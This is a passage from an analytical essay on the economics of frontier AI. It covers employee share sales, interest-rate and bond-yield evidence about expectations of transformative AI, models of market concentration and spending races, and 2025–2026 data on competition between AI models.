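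OpenAI's employees had a chance to act on that argument in October 2025. Current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors at a $500 billion valuation, according to *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025). More than 600 people took part. The company required them to have held their shares for at least two years, so for many it was the first chance to sell since the launch of ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million at investors' request, and that about 75 people sold the maximum. Those 75 sold about a third of the total, and the others sold roughly $8 million each on average.

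Employees could have sold up to $10.3 billion in shares, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025), but they sold about 64% of that. People at the company took this as a sign of confidence. It may be, but someone who believed in the permanent underclass would also want to keep shares in a leading AI company. The totals also don't show how much of their own wealth people sold. An employee who sold $8 million of $12 million in shares diversified far more than one who sold $30 million of $300 million, and the second may have stopped only because of the limit.

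Knowing what the sellers bought would help most. Shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI labs use, would support the wealth account, while houses and index funds would suggest ordinary caution. The timing of the sale is weak evidence of what employees believed, because the company chose it. Ghaffary notes that such sales help a company keep its staff, and Meta was offering some researchers pay packages of more than $100 million. A few months later, Anthropic was arranging a sale for its employees at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026).

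MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires* reports that several OpenAI employees who sold shares put their remaining ones into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity. Anthropic's staff have promised billions of dollars to non-profit organisations, many of which work to prevent disasters caused by AI. Such gifts can reduce a donor's taxes, but someone whose main aim was to secure their family a high place in a frozen distribution of wealth would not give away billions. These donors either thought they already had enough or cared more about what AI would do to everyone else.

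### Changing jobs, retiring and giving up saving

Sun's best evidence about job choices is about people who left universities and independent work. A friend doing an AI doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to graduate early to join AI labs, and had chosen their dissertation topics with that in mind. Sun also watched independent writers and policy researchers leave for the labs. On 80,000 Hours, she accepted that this might be "a normal amount of 'people like money'", but she thought so many people were moving to so few companies because the AI community kept telling them that anyone without shares in frontier AI would have no economic leverage later.

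The difference in pay could explain most of this by itself. A doctoral student who joins a lab may earn many times a university stipend, which is attractive whatever the student believes about the future of labour. A better test would look at people who could earn as much elsewhere, for instance at a trading firm, but without shares in an AI company. If they still preferred the labs and said the shares were the reason, the wealth explanation would account for something that salary could not.

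Older workers had to decide whether to leave. If the next few years are the last in which people can earn money, they should stay for as long as their employer will pay them. In April 2026 Microsoft made its first voluntary buyout offer, to American employees whose age and years of service added up to at least 70. The plan reportedly targeted about 7% of the workforce. Fortune (2026) reports that the offer made it easier for some to decide to retire, particularly those without children. People without children have no heirs to protect from falling into an underclass, but they also need less money to retire on, so either could explain their choice. Long-serving Microsoft employees may also have already saved enough.

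Some AI researchers have instead stopped saving for retirement because they expect AI to destroy humanity first, according to a report in The Atlantic that Tangermann summarises in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*. They take advanced AI at least as seriously as anyone who fears ending up in the underclass, but they respond in the opposite way. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich also has little reason to save. Only people who expect AI to create great wealth that they will not share in have a reason to save as much as they can.

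### What interest rates can show

If investors in general expected AI to transform the economy soon, long-term interest rates should reflect it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that rates should rise a great deal. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead have none. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer more. Economists often write the relationship roughly as:

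r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the expected growth of consumption, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and δ is 0, then r is 3%. If g rises to 30% a year, the level Chow and colleagues use to define a successful transformation, r rises to 31%.

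Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using bonds whose payments rise with inflation, since the yields on these bonds measure real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real yields tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The data cover only a few decades, so many of these periods overlap. They therefore also calculated real rates from surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries, and again found that higher expected growth went with higher rates.

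Long-term rates have not risen as this theory would require. In an earlier online post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong. When Halperin checked again on 31 March 2026 for the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its historical range. Halperin contrasted this with people in San Francisco, who were redirecting tens of billions of dollars and their own careers because they expected another industrial revolution.

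A rate of 2.75% is stronger evidence that investors aren't confident AI will transform the world than that they aren't worried it might. Suppose a bond pays out once, in 30 years, and the money will be worthless to its owner if AI has transformed the world by then. A 20% chance of transformation makes the bond worth 20% less today, which raises its yield by only about 0.7 percentage points a year. A 90% chance would raise it by nearly 8 points. Investors could therefore believe transformation had a one in five chance, as many people who joke about the underclass perhaps do, without pushing rates outside their usual range.

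It is also unclear whether the wealth account implies higher or lower interest rates. Chow and colleagues assume that savers will share in the growth. But a worker who expects to lose all wages has a reason to save more, and extra saving lowers rates. In Maresca's 2025 model, rates rise despite the extra saving because owning bonds gives no claim on AI labour. In a later Maresca paper, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth jumps from 2% to 11%, but the rate on safe assets falls to almost zero and the extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Low interest rates are therefore weak evidence against the belief that labour will lose its value.

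*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looked instead for short-term reactions in US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outsiders had already tried some of the models.

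Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi ran two checks. They repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years, and separately shifted the bond data backwards and forwards in time while keeping the real release dates. They also divided the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus, in the three weeks on either side, had moved their expected date for AGI earlier or later. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect on yields, after correction for the number of bonds tested:

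| Releases | Trading days on each side | Random dates | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| AGI date moved earlier (17) | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| AGI date moved earlier (17) | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| AGI date moved later (13) | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| AGI date moved later (13) | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence is good for the shorter period and for releases that made AGI seem closer, and weaker otherwise. The pattern held when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three of the releases, though dropping some combinations made it statistically insignificant. Investors seem to react to AI news, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predict. If γ is 2, the formula above implies that an average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme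 outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. Good news about AI may make rich shareholders richer, and they save much of what they gain. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron's response to an earlier version of the study, suggests that such news may also improve the American government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Maresca's later model comes closest to the wealth account. In it, progress in AI benefits shareholders, while other households expect to consume less and buy safe bonds. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Andrews and Farboodi's finding that neither the American stock market as a whole nor Nvidia's share price moved consistently around the releases.

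The economist Daniel Björkegren repeated the analysis in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) and found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical open-weight release. When open and closed releases were combined, the cumulative effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may expect the two kinds of model to have different economic effects, but it is difficult to see why only closed models would make people fear for the value of their labour.

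### The weak job market

Software engineers also had reasons to worry that did not depend on a theory about the end of labour. Sun told Truex that they had long felt on top of the world, earning six-figure salaries at 22, until layoffs and AI convinced many that they were running out of time to find a good job and build wealth. Early in 2026 the payments company Block laid off nearly half its staff, and its shares rose 25% in after-hours trading. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, told Sun that when some chief executives say they are cutting jobs because of AI, others feel they have to do the same. As a result, companies may lay people off before AI can do their work.

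Young people had the hardest time. Fortune cites a Stanford study that found a 13% fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. In their August 2026 study, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found employment in this group 19% below that of its peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, though total employment had not noticeably dropped. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused, but graduates who cannot find work have reason to be anxious either way.

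On jasmi.news, Sun writes that people in their twenties in China and the US talk and joke about economic insecurity in strikingly similar ways, although youth unemployment in Chinese cities has been high for years for reasons other than AI. The government greatly expanded university enrolment from 1999, and China now has more graduates than suitable office jobs. When Sun told a 24-year-old cousin in China that American graduates blamed AI for their difficulties, he scoffed and said the problem there was too many people. If young people in China make similar jokes without blaming AI, a shortage of good jobs may explain much of the American mood too.

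Fear of losing a job now could explain why a graduate takes the first offer from an AI lab, why an engineer works on Saturdays, and why an employee sells shares when the company allows it. This explanation fits young and easily replaced workers best. It does not fit the researchers to whom Meta was offering more than $100 million, who could expect another offer within days of losing a job. Nor does it explain why people spoke of needing $10 million, or why Sun's young contacts wanted shares as well as salaries. The belief that all labour will lose its value could explain those facts, but so could simply wanting to be rich in an expensive city full of richer people.

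The clearest evidence that workers held this belief would be people who had no reason to fear dismissal, already had $10 million, and kept working extreme hours to own more of an AI company. Sun met Anthropic employees who talked about a world without work while working 80-hour weeks. But when she asked researchers at the labs why they were building a technology they expected to displace millions of workers, the more common answer was that it would cure diseases and make goods cheap. Others told her that if they stopped, a rival would build it anyway, so they might as well have a stake in it.

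## How a market for AI models could be won by one or a few firms

Lab researchers who said that a rival would build the technology anyway were talking about competition between firms, the subject of the market account. One or a few firms can gain most of a market in several ways, and people discussing AI often group these together as "network effects". Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, lists economies of scale, network effects and data advantages in a single sentence as causes of concentration. Each depends on a different fact about AI models, and some favour a single winner while others protect several firms at once.

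### Fixed costs and the number of firms

Developing a frontier model costs a great deal, while answering one more question costs little. The average cost of serving a user is therefore:

average cost = F/N + c

A firm's average yearly cost per user is F/N + c, where F is what it spends on development each year, N is its number of users, and c is the yearly cost of running the model for one user. Suppose F is $5 billion and c is $20. The average cost is $520 for a firm with 10 million users, $70 for one with 100 million, and $25 for one with a billion, so small firms can't compete on price. But a firm with 500 million users has an average cost of $30, only $5 more than a rival twice its size, so this mechanism leaves room for a few large firms. Size also matters less when c is high, as it is for models that reason at length before they answer.

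In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) studied the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. They point out that spending on computing for frontier models had grown about threefold a year over the previous 15 years. As competitive models become more expensive to develop, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra do not know whether it will grow faster than the cost of a competitive model.

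The market has room for fewer firms if development costs grow faster than the revenue left after paying to run the models. Suppose that this remaining revenue is $60 billion a year across the market, and that a competitive model costs $6 billion a year to develop. The market then has room for at most ten firms. If development costs triple every year while the remaining revenue doubles, there is room for at most six firms after one year, four after two and two after three. If both triple, there is still room for ten.

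When AI models are nearly identical, sellers undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of running the model, and nobody recovers the cost of development. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of 2024 was close to this point. Such a market cannot last unless some firms leave, the products become more different, or investors keep covering the losses.

### Network effects and installed bases

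A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) is the classic analysis. Telephones have a direct network effect, since each new subscriber is someone else to call. Computers have an indirect one, because programmers write more software for the kinds of computer that many people own.

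In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is what the product would be worth to that buyer if nobody else used it, and v(y) is the extra value of belonging to a network that the buyer expects to have y users. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, which can make it dominate.

This outcome requires a very strong network effect. Katz and Shapiro's equations imply that when two firms sell products that do not work together, one firm can take the whole market only if the value its network adds for each buyer, v(y), is at least as large as the most any buyer would pay for the product without a network (the highest r) minus the cost of production. A telephone easily meets this condition because it is worthless to someone who owns the only one. A chatbot would be nearly as useful to its only user as to one of a billion users. Korinek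 and Vipra likewise conclude that ChatGPT users gain little directly when others join.

Indirect effects are more plausible. Within about a year after OpenAI invited people to build custom versions of ChatGPT, they had made more than 100,000, some of which connected it to outside services such as travel planners. If developers wrote mainly for the most popular model, that model would become more useful and attract still more users. But if the same software works with any model, the whole industry shares the benefit. In Katz and Shapiro's economic model, firms with fully compatible products divide the market equally. They also found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small ones tend to favour it.

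*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) describes how a market with competing, incompatible networks often "tips" to one firm. At first, random events and good offers can move the market either way. Once it has tipped, new firms often find it hard to enter because buyers expect the established network to stay ahead.

### Arthur's model of early chance

The economist Brian Arthur showed how chance can decide which product wins. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined an island where many people get cars at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone joins it. Nobody can predict which side that will be, and it need not be the better one.

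In Arthur's formal model, customers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology becomes more valuable with every customer who has already adopted it. The payoffs below follow an example in Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, where a and b are the numbers of previous adopters:

| Customer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
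|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + a/10 | 8 + b/10 |
| Prefers B | 8 + a/10 | 10 + b/10 |

At first all customers follow their own taste, so the lead moves up and down like a tally of coin tosses. Once one technology is more than 20 customers ahead, even people who prefer the other do better with the leader, and everyone chooses the leader from then on. One technology reaches a lead of 21 after 441 customers on average. A head start of ten customers raises a technology's chance of winning from 50% to 74%. If technologies instead become less valuable as more people adopt them, the two share the market and early accidents do not matter.

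Arthur also showed that customers can settle on the worse technology. In another of Puffert's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first customer and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 3 with every ten. Each customer in turn chooses A, although everyone would be better off if they had all chosen B. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that B's owner could prevent this by paying people to adopt it. The first customer would need a subsidy of 6 and the next 5.7, falling to nothing after 20 customers, for a total of 63. After 90 customers B would be worth 31 and A still only 10, so the owner could recover the whole subsidy from the next three customers. Puffert replies that people often cannot foresee which technology will turn out better.

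Arthur assumed that nobody owns the competing technologies, but AI models have owners who can buy an early lead with free products and low prices, so money may matter more than luck. He also assumed that customers never switch and that each technology's basic value stays the same. With the payoffs in the table, a new version of B worth 5 more to everyone would cancel a lead of 50 customers. AI companies release new versions every few months, so an early lead in users is much less secure than in Arthur's model.

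### Learning from users' data

A firm with more users collects more data, which may help it improve its product and attract still more users. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, discuss seven factors that decide whether this gives a lasting advantage:

- The data has to add a lot to the product's value. It does for TikTok's recommendations, but people buy televisions for the picture.
- More data has to remain useful even when the firm already has a great deal. A smart thermostat quickly learns its owner's habits, which helps explain why Nest, the first company to make one, soon faced strong competitors.
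- The data must not go out of date too quickly.
- A rival with less data must not have more scope to learn, for example because it has a better algorithm.
- Rivals must be unable to copy the improvements that the data makes possible.
- Rivals must have no good substitute for the data.
- Data from one user has to improve the product for other users.

Language models don't meet some of these conditions well. Developers train them largely on text from the internet and, increasingly, on text generated by other models, both of which can partly substitute for users' data. Korinek and Vipra say that users' data is not the main source of improvements in quality. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can even favour the firm behind if extra data loses its value quickly enough.

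Users' data could matter more when a product has to handle rare cases. Hagiu and Wright observe that a driver-assistance system may reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of data, but most of its economic value depends on the last few percentage points. The same may be true of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time. A company that sees millions of real tasks fail could learn about mistakes its rivals have never encountered.

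*Data-enabled learning*, a second article by Hagiu and Wright, adds that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lead to lock-in. Data that improves the product only for the person who supplied it does not help a firm win new customers, but it makes existing customers less willing to leave.

### Switching costs

A switching cost is the money, time or data a customer loses by changing supplier. A chatbot that remembers a user's projects and preferences creates one, because a new chatbot would have to learn them from scratch. This barrier is weaker if users can export the stored memory as text and give it to another chatbot. Companies face larger switching costs because they connect models to their own software, test them and train staff to use them. If changing models costs a company $1 million and the new model saves it $200,000 a year, the change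 takes five years to pay for itself, and by then both models will be long out of date.

Switching costs do not usually produce a single winner. Farrell and Klemperer explain that a firm with many existing customers has a reason to charge them high prices, because they cannot easily leave. If it must charge everyone the same price, new customers tend to choose smaller, cheaper rivals, and market shares become more equal. Switching costs also make it hard for a newcomer to take many customers from any established firm, large or small. They would strongly favour one firm only if it already had most of the customers when the market stopped growing.

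Habit also tends to keep people with one chatbot. Korinek and Vipra add that flat monthly subscriptions discourage people from paying for several, since the second costs as much as the first even if they rarely use it.

### Chips, cloud computing and distribution

A company can also win by controlling something its rivals need. Google designs its own AI chips, runs data centres, owns YouTube's videos and can put its models into Gmail. When Korinek and Vipra wrote in 2024, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud computing provider while also developing competing models. OpenAI asked investors in its October 2024 funding round not to invest in its rivals.

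Such control can decide the market only if rivals can't buy elsewhere and the owner gains more by refusing to sell to them than by selling. Google was a preferred cloud provider to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's, so Google evidently expected to gain more from the sale or the partnership than from refusing. A firm that owns several stages of production can also charge lower prices, because it doesn't have to add a profit margin at each stage.

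A chipmaker, rather than an AI lab, may control the scarce input. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics chips in data centres. If chips stay scarce and many labs have good models, the chipmaker can take much of the profit the labs hoped to win from one another.

### AI that speeds up its maker's research

The remaining mechanism is specific to AI, where a lab can use its best model to help develop the next one. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop" and argue that it may allow the leading lab to pull further and further ahead, as long as progress does not become harder too quickly. For example, if each new model makes research 20% faster but the next improvement takes 30% more work, progress still slows.

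Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this process from the point when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The speed of progress is:

dF/dt = θ·e^(ρF)·(xK)^ε

F measures capability on a scale from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. K is computing power, x is the share of it that the lab uses for research, and θ sets the overall speed. Gan chooses ρ so that research with a given amount of computing power is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. With ε at one half, a lab needs four times the computing power to double its research speed. In this illustrative scenario, computing power doubles every six months and the whole period takes 18 months, of which the lab needs about 15 to get halfway up the capability scale.

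In this model, a leader can pull further ahead in capability while its lead in time shrinks. Suppose a second lab has the same computing power as the leader at every date but starts a month later. When the second lab starts, the leader is about 1% of the way along the scale, and when the leader finishes, the second lab is about 11 percentage points behind. But Gan's equations imply that the second lab will finish only about 11 days later, because by then both labs have so much computing power that it can do the leader's first month of work in that time.

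The leader therefore needs another advantage to stay ahead. It could earn more from its better model and buy more computing power than its rivals, or it could use its brief lead in capability to do something they cannot undo. The second possibility matters more in arguments about rival states. Without either, the feedback loop speeds up every firm and the leader stays ahead for only a few days.

The strength of the loop so far is also uncertain. Google said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that its own progress had not sped up significantly. But a month later, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

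### Why belief in a single winner is enough to start a race

Firms may race even if none of these mechanisms works, because they have to decide how much to spend before they know whether any of them will. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, a page about Arthur's work, says that Silicon Valley had embraced the idea of increasing returns by the 1990s. It quotes Eric Schmidt, later Google's chief executive, as saying that Sun Microsystems launched Java "based on Arthur's ideas". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) goes further, claiming that AI companies believe the winner of the race to AGI will in effect decide humanity's fate, and that this belief raises their spending on research.

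Economists analyse such races with a model named after Gordon Tullock. Several firms compete for one prize, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A firm that spends x while its rivals together spend X expects a profit of:

V·x/(x + X) − x

V is the value of the prize. An extra dollar of spending raises the firm's expected winnings by V·X/(x + X)², and the firm keeps spending until this falls to one dollar. If there are n identical firms, X equals (n − 1)x, and each firm spends:

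x = V(n − 1)/n²

For a prize of $1,000 billion, the results are as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Number of firms | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 3 | 222 | 667 | 111 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 10 |

If five firms compete, together they spend four fifths of the prize's value on the race. One firm ends up $840 billion ahead and the other four lose $160 billion each. They would all be better off if they agreed to spend half as much, since their chances of winning would stay the same, but each would then have a reason to spend more than the others.

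The calculation holds even if the prize does not exist. Suppose the five firms spend $160 billion each, and the market then turns out to have room for all of them, with total profits of $300 billion. Each firm receives $60 billion and loses $100 billion, but its spending was still reasonable given what it believed.

The model also suggests that sceptics will leave. If four firms believe in the $1,000 billion prize, they will spend $750 billion between them. A fifth firm will then spend money only if it values the prize at more than $750 billion. The firms still in such a race are therefore likely to be those that expect the largest prize, whether or not their expectations are realistic.

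These results depend on the strong assumptions that the firms are identical, care only about expected profit, know the value of the prize, choose their spending at the same time and cannot get any of it back. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a more general formula, in which each of n firms expects a profit of V[1/n − τ(n − 1)/n²], as long as this is positive. Here τ measures how strongly a firm's relative spending affects its chances, and it is set to 1 in the table. With five firms, a τ of 0.5 would halve their spending, and a τ of 1.25 would leave them with no expected profit. Nobody knows the value of τ for frontier AI, where a good idea may improve a firm's chances more than another data centre would.

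In the standard model, firms spend the same fraction of the prize however large it is. But *Success functions in large contests* (2024) describes a contest in which the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort, and competitors spend a larger fraction of the prize as it grows.

When a contest has several rounds, a competitor who has fallen behind may become discouraged and spend less. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected total spending in such a contest is less than the value of the prize. If equal effort gives two competitors an even chance in each round, together they spend less than 75% of the prize in a best-of-three contest and less than 87.5% in a best-of-five. These upper limits rise towards the whole prize as the contest gets longer. Two firms in the single-round contest above spend 50%, so adding rounds does not necessarily reduce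 the waste. But successive generations of AI models resemble such rounds, and a lab that fell far behind might give up before it had spent everything.

Spending also falls if second place pays, but only slightly. Suppose the winner gets $600 billion and the runner-up, chosen by the same rule from the remaining four firms, gets $400 billion. Each of the five firms then spends $140 billion instead of $160 billion. The drop is small because the firms now compete for second place as well. Guaranteed shares reduce spending much more. If every firm receives $100 billion regardless of the result and they compete only for the other $500 billion, each spends $80 billion. A market in which all the main competitors can expect a decent profit should therefore lead to much less spending than one with two big winners.

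Two models of AI development add the risk of a disaster that would harm every lab. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest as fast as they can, even though they expect to lose by doing so. Sharing enough of the prize removes this region. In Gan's scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to pass through the dangerous period, while a common limit on research would lengthen it to 69 months.

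Gan calculates that one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by 0.083 when the labs are racing. A lab that was only impatient and bore only part of the risk it created would give up a reduction of just 0.0075 to save a month. The wish to beat rivals has to explain the rest. However, Gan set the strength of that wish so that the labs would put half their computing power into research. The result is therefore an estimate of how strongly labs would need to care about winning to race this fast, and it isn't evidence that they do.

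### Do leads last?

Critics of the market account say that AI companies cannot keep their discoveries to themselves. Researchers change jobs and take their knowledge with them. A released model also shows rivals what is possible and lets them study how it behaves. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly the best model. Little more than a year later, 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. In the extreme case of Gan's model, where every lab publishes its findings immediately, no lab can get ahead and the contest disappears.

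The usual reply is that computing power doesn't spread the way ideas do. A new lab may learn a rival's method in weeks but need years to build the data centres to use it on the same scale. Labs have also become more secretive. Korinek and Vipra note that most shared their research fairly freely before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but that competition has since ended this. These are good reasons to expect few newcomers but much weaker reasons to expect a single winner, since several companies already have enormous data centres and can copy one another.

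Models are also easy to replace, because customers can put the same question to any of them. In November 2024, users who compared answers from the two highest-ranked models preferred the leader's only about 55% of the time. But habit and switching costs can keep customers with a firm after it loses its lead in quality. OpenAI still had far more users than its rivals after they caught up with its technology, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its head start.

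Constant retraining makes it harder still to stay ahead. A lab that has spent billions on the best model may have only a few months to profit from it before another lab releases a better one. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, observe that such rapid progress can prevent any firm from gaining lasting dominance, although they also expect scarce data, computing power and talent to keep the market concentrated. Retraining adds to that concentration because labs must pay the fixed cost again for each new model, which drives out firms that cannot afford it.

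Together, these arguments suggest that the market is more likely to end up with a few large firms than with a monopoly, unless AI-accelerated research gives one lab an advantage that others can't copy. A few firms could still make large profits if they stopped undercutting one another. Korinek and Vipra point out that digital platforms in the early 2000s also went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses, after which most of them disappeared and the survivors earned monopoly profits. Low prices and many competitors could therefore last for a time even if the market account is right. The account would be less plausible if the weaker labs kept finding money to continue, or if new ones entered whenever the survivors raised their prices.

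## What happened to competition between AI models in 2025 and 2026

If the winner-take-all explanation is right, one or a few companies should pull ahead and stay there. In 2025 and 2026, Nvidia still dominated chips and ChatGPT was still the most popular chatbot, but among the models that software developers pay to use, the lead kept passing from one company to another.

### Chips and cloud computing

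Nvidia sold nearly all the graphics chips in data centres in early 2024. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua. That was double its revenue a year earlier, and $65.3 billion of it was profit. This growth suggests that Google's own AI chips did not take much business from Nvidia.

Amazon led cloud computing in 2025, with Microsoft and Google as its main rivals, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. These companies' ties to particular AI labs changed. Microsoft lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing, though it kept a 20% share of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic sells its models directly and through all three cloud companies (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*), so none of the three can easily cut it off from customers.

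### Which models developers used

Most of the detailed evidence about models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one connection. Anthropic's models accounted for up to half of use there early in 2025. Google's had just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took the lead after it released a fast, cheap coding model in late August. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten models developers used most in December 2025 had existed in February.

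The lead changed almost as quickly in 2026. ifanr's *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenRouter's annual report, compares the shares of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic had 68% of the four companies' total at one point in June, but by September OpenAI had almost caught up, with 39% to Anthropic's 40%. A new Claude model then raised Anthropic's share to 52%. In November, Google's share rose from 19% to 34% within two weeks. That month, 84% of all tokens on OpenRouter went to models less than three months old.

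The best model now keeps its lead in ability for less time, too. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each had the highest score on a combined set of tests for about a year, according to Demirer and colleagues. Since about April 2024, a different model has taken first place much more often, usually by a small margin.

A few companies still had most of the business at any one time. Economists measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 3,333 for three equal companies. Demirer and colleagues put it between 3,000 and 5,000 for most kinds of task on OpenRouter in 2025, such as programming or marketing. For translation it approached 8,000, which is about what it would be if one company had nearly 90% of the market. But different companies led in different tasks, so the index for OpenRouter as a whole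 was much lower.

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* notes that these figures leave out people who use chatbots, companies that buy directly from a lab or a cloud provider, and companies that run models on their own computers. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young companies, and they use models mainly for programming and role-play. Developers who choose a marketplace with hundreds of models are also probably more willing than most to change supplier, so the data likely exaggerate turnover in the market as a whole.

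### Do customers leave when a better model appears?

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, followed daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and examined three important model releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped at once, but use of other companies' models did not visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users quickly, with no clear drop in the use of rival models.

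This loyalty is surprising, because developers on OpenRouter can change models easily and some had good reason to. Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper than Claude 3.7 Sonnet ($1.25 per million tokens against $3) and scored higher on a coding test (72.9% against 60.4%). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the tests didn't measure, or may have worked better with popular coding tools. But the evidence of loyalty comes from simple before-and-after comparisons, and another event in the same weeks could have hidden some switching. Google also capped usage of the free trial version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

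Demirer and colleagues saw the same pattern when Claude Sonnet 4 appeared, though many customers kept using the older version. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes a workshop where economists were surprised that so many users stayed with old models. They wondered whether testing a new model costs developers more than it seems to. That would be the kind of switching cost that protects established firms from newcomers.

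Customers are harder to lock in when they use several suppliers at once, which economists call multihoming. Fradkin found that the users of each of two coding apps and two chat apps relied on a mix of models, but each user could still have been loyal to a single model. Demirer and colleagues therefore also examined individual firms on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to about 50%. Most of these firms still gave over 90% of their use to one model, so they were probably only experimenting with the others.

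The Azure data probably include more large, established firms than OpenRouter's, but OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time. A firm using two models may have bought both from OpenAI, and a firm that also bought Claude from Amazon would look loyal to OpenAI. The data therefore show how many models firms use, but not reliably how many companies they buy from.

### Prices and open-weight models

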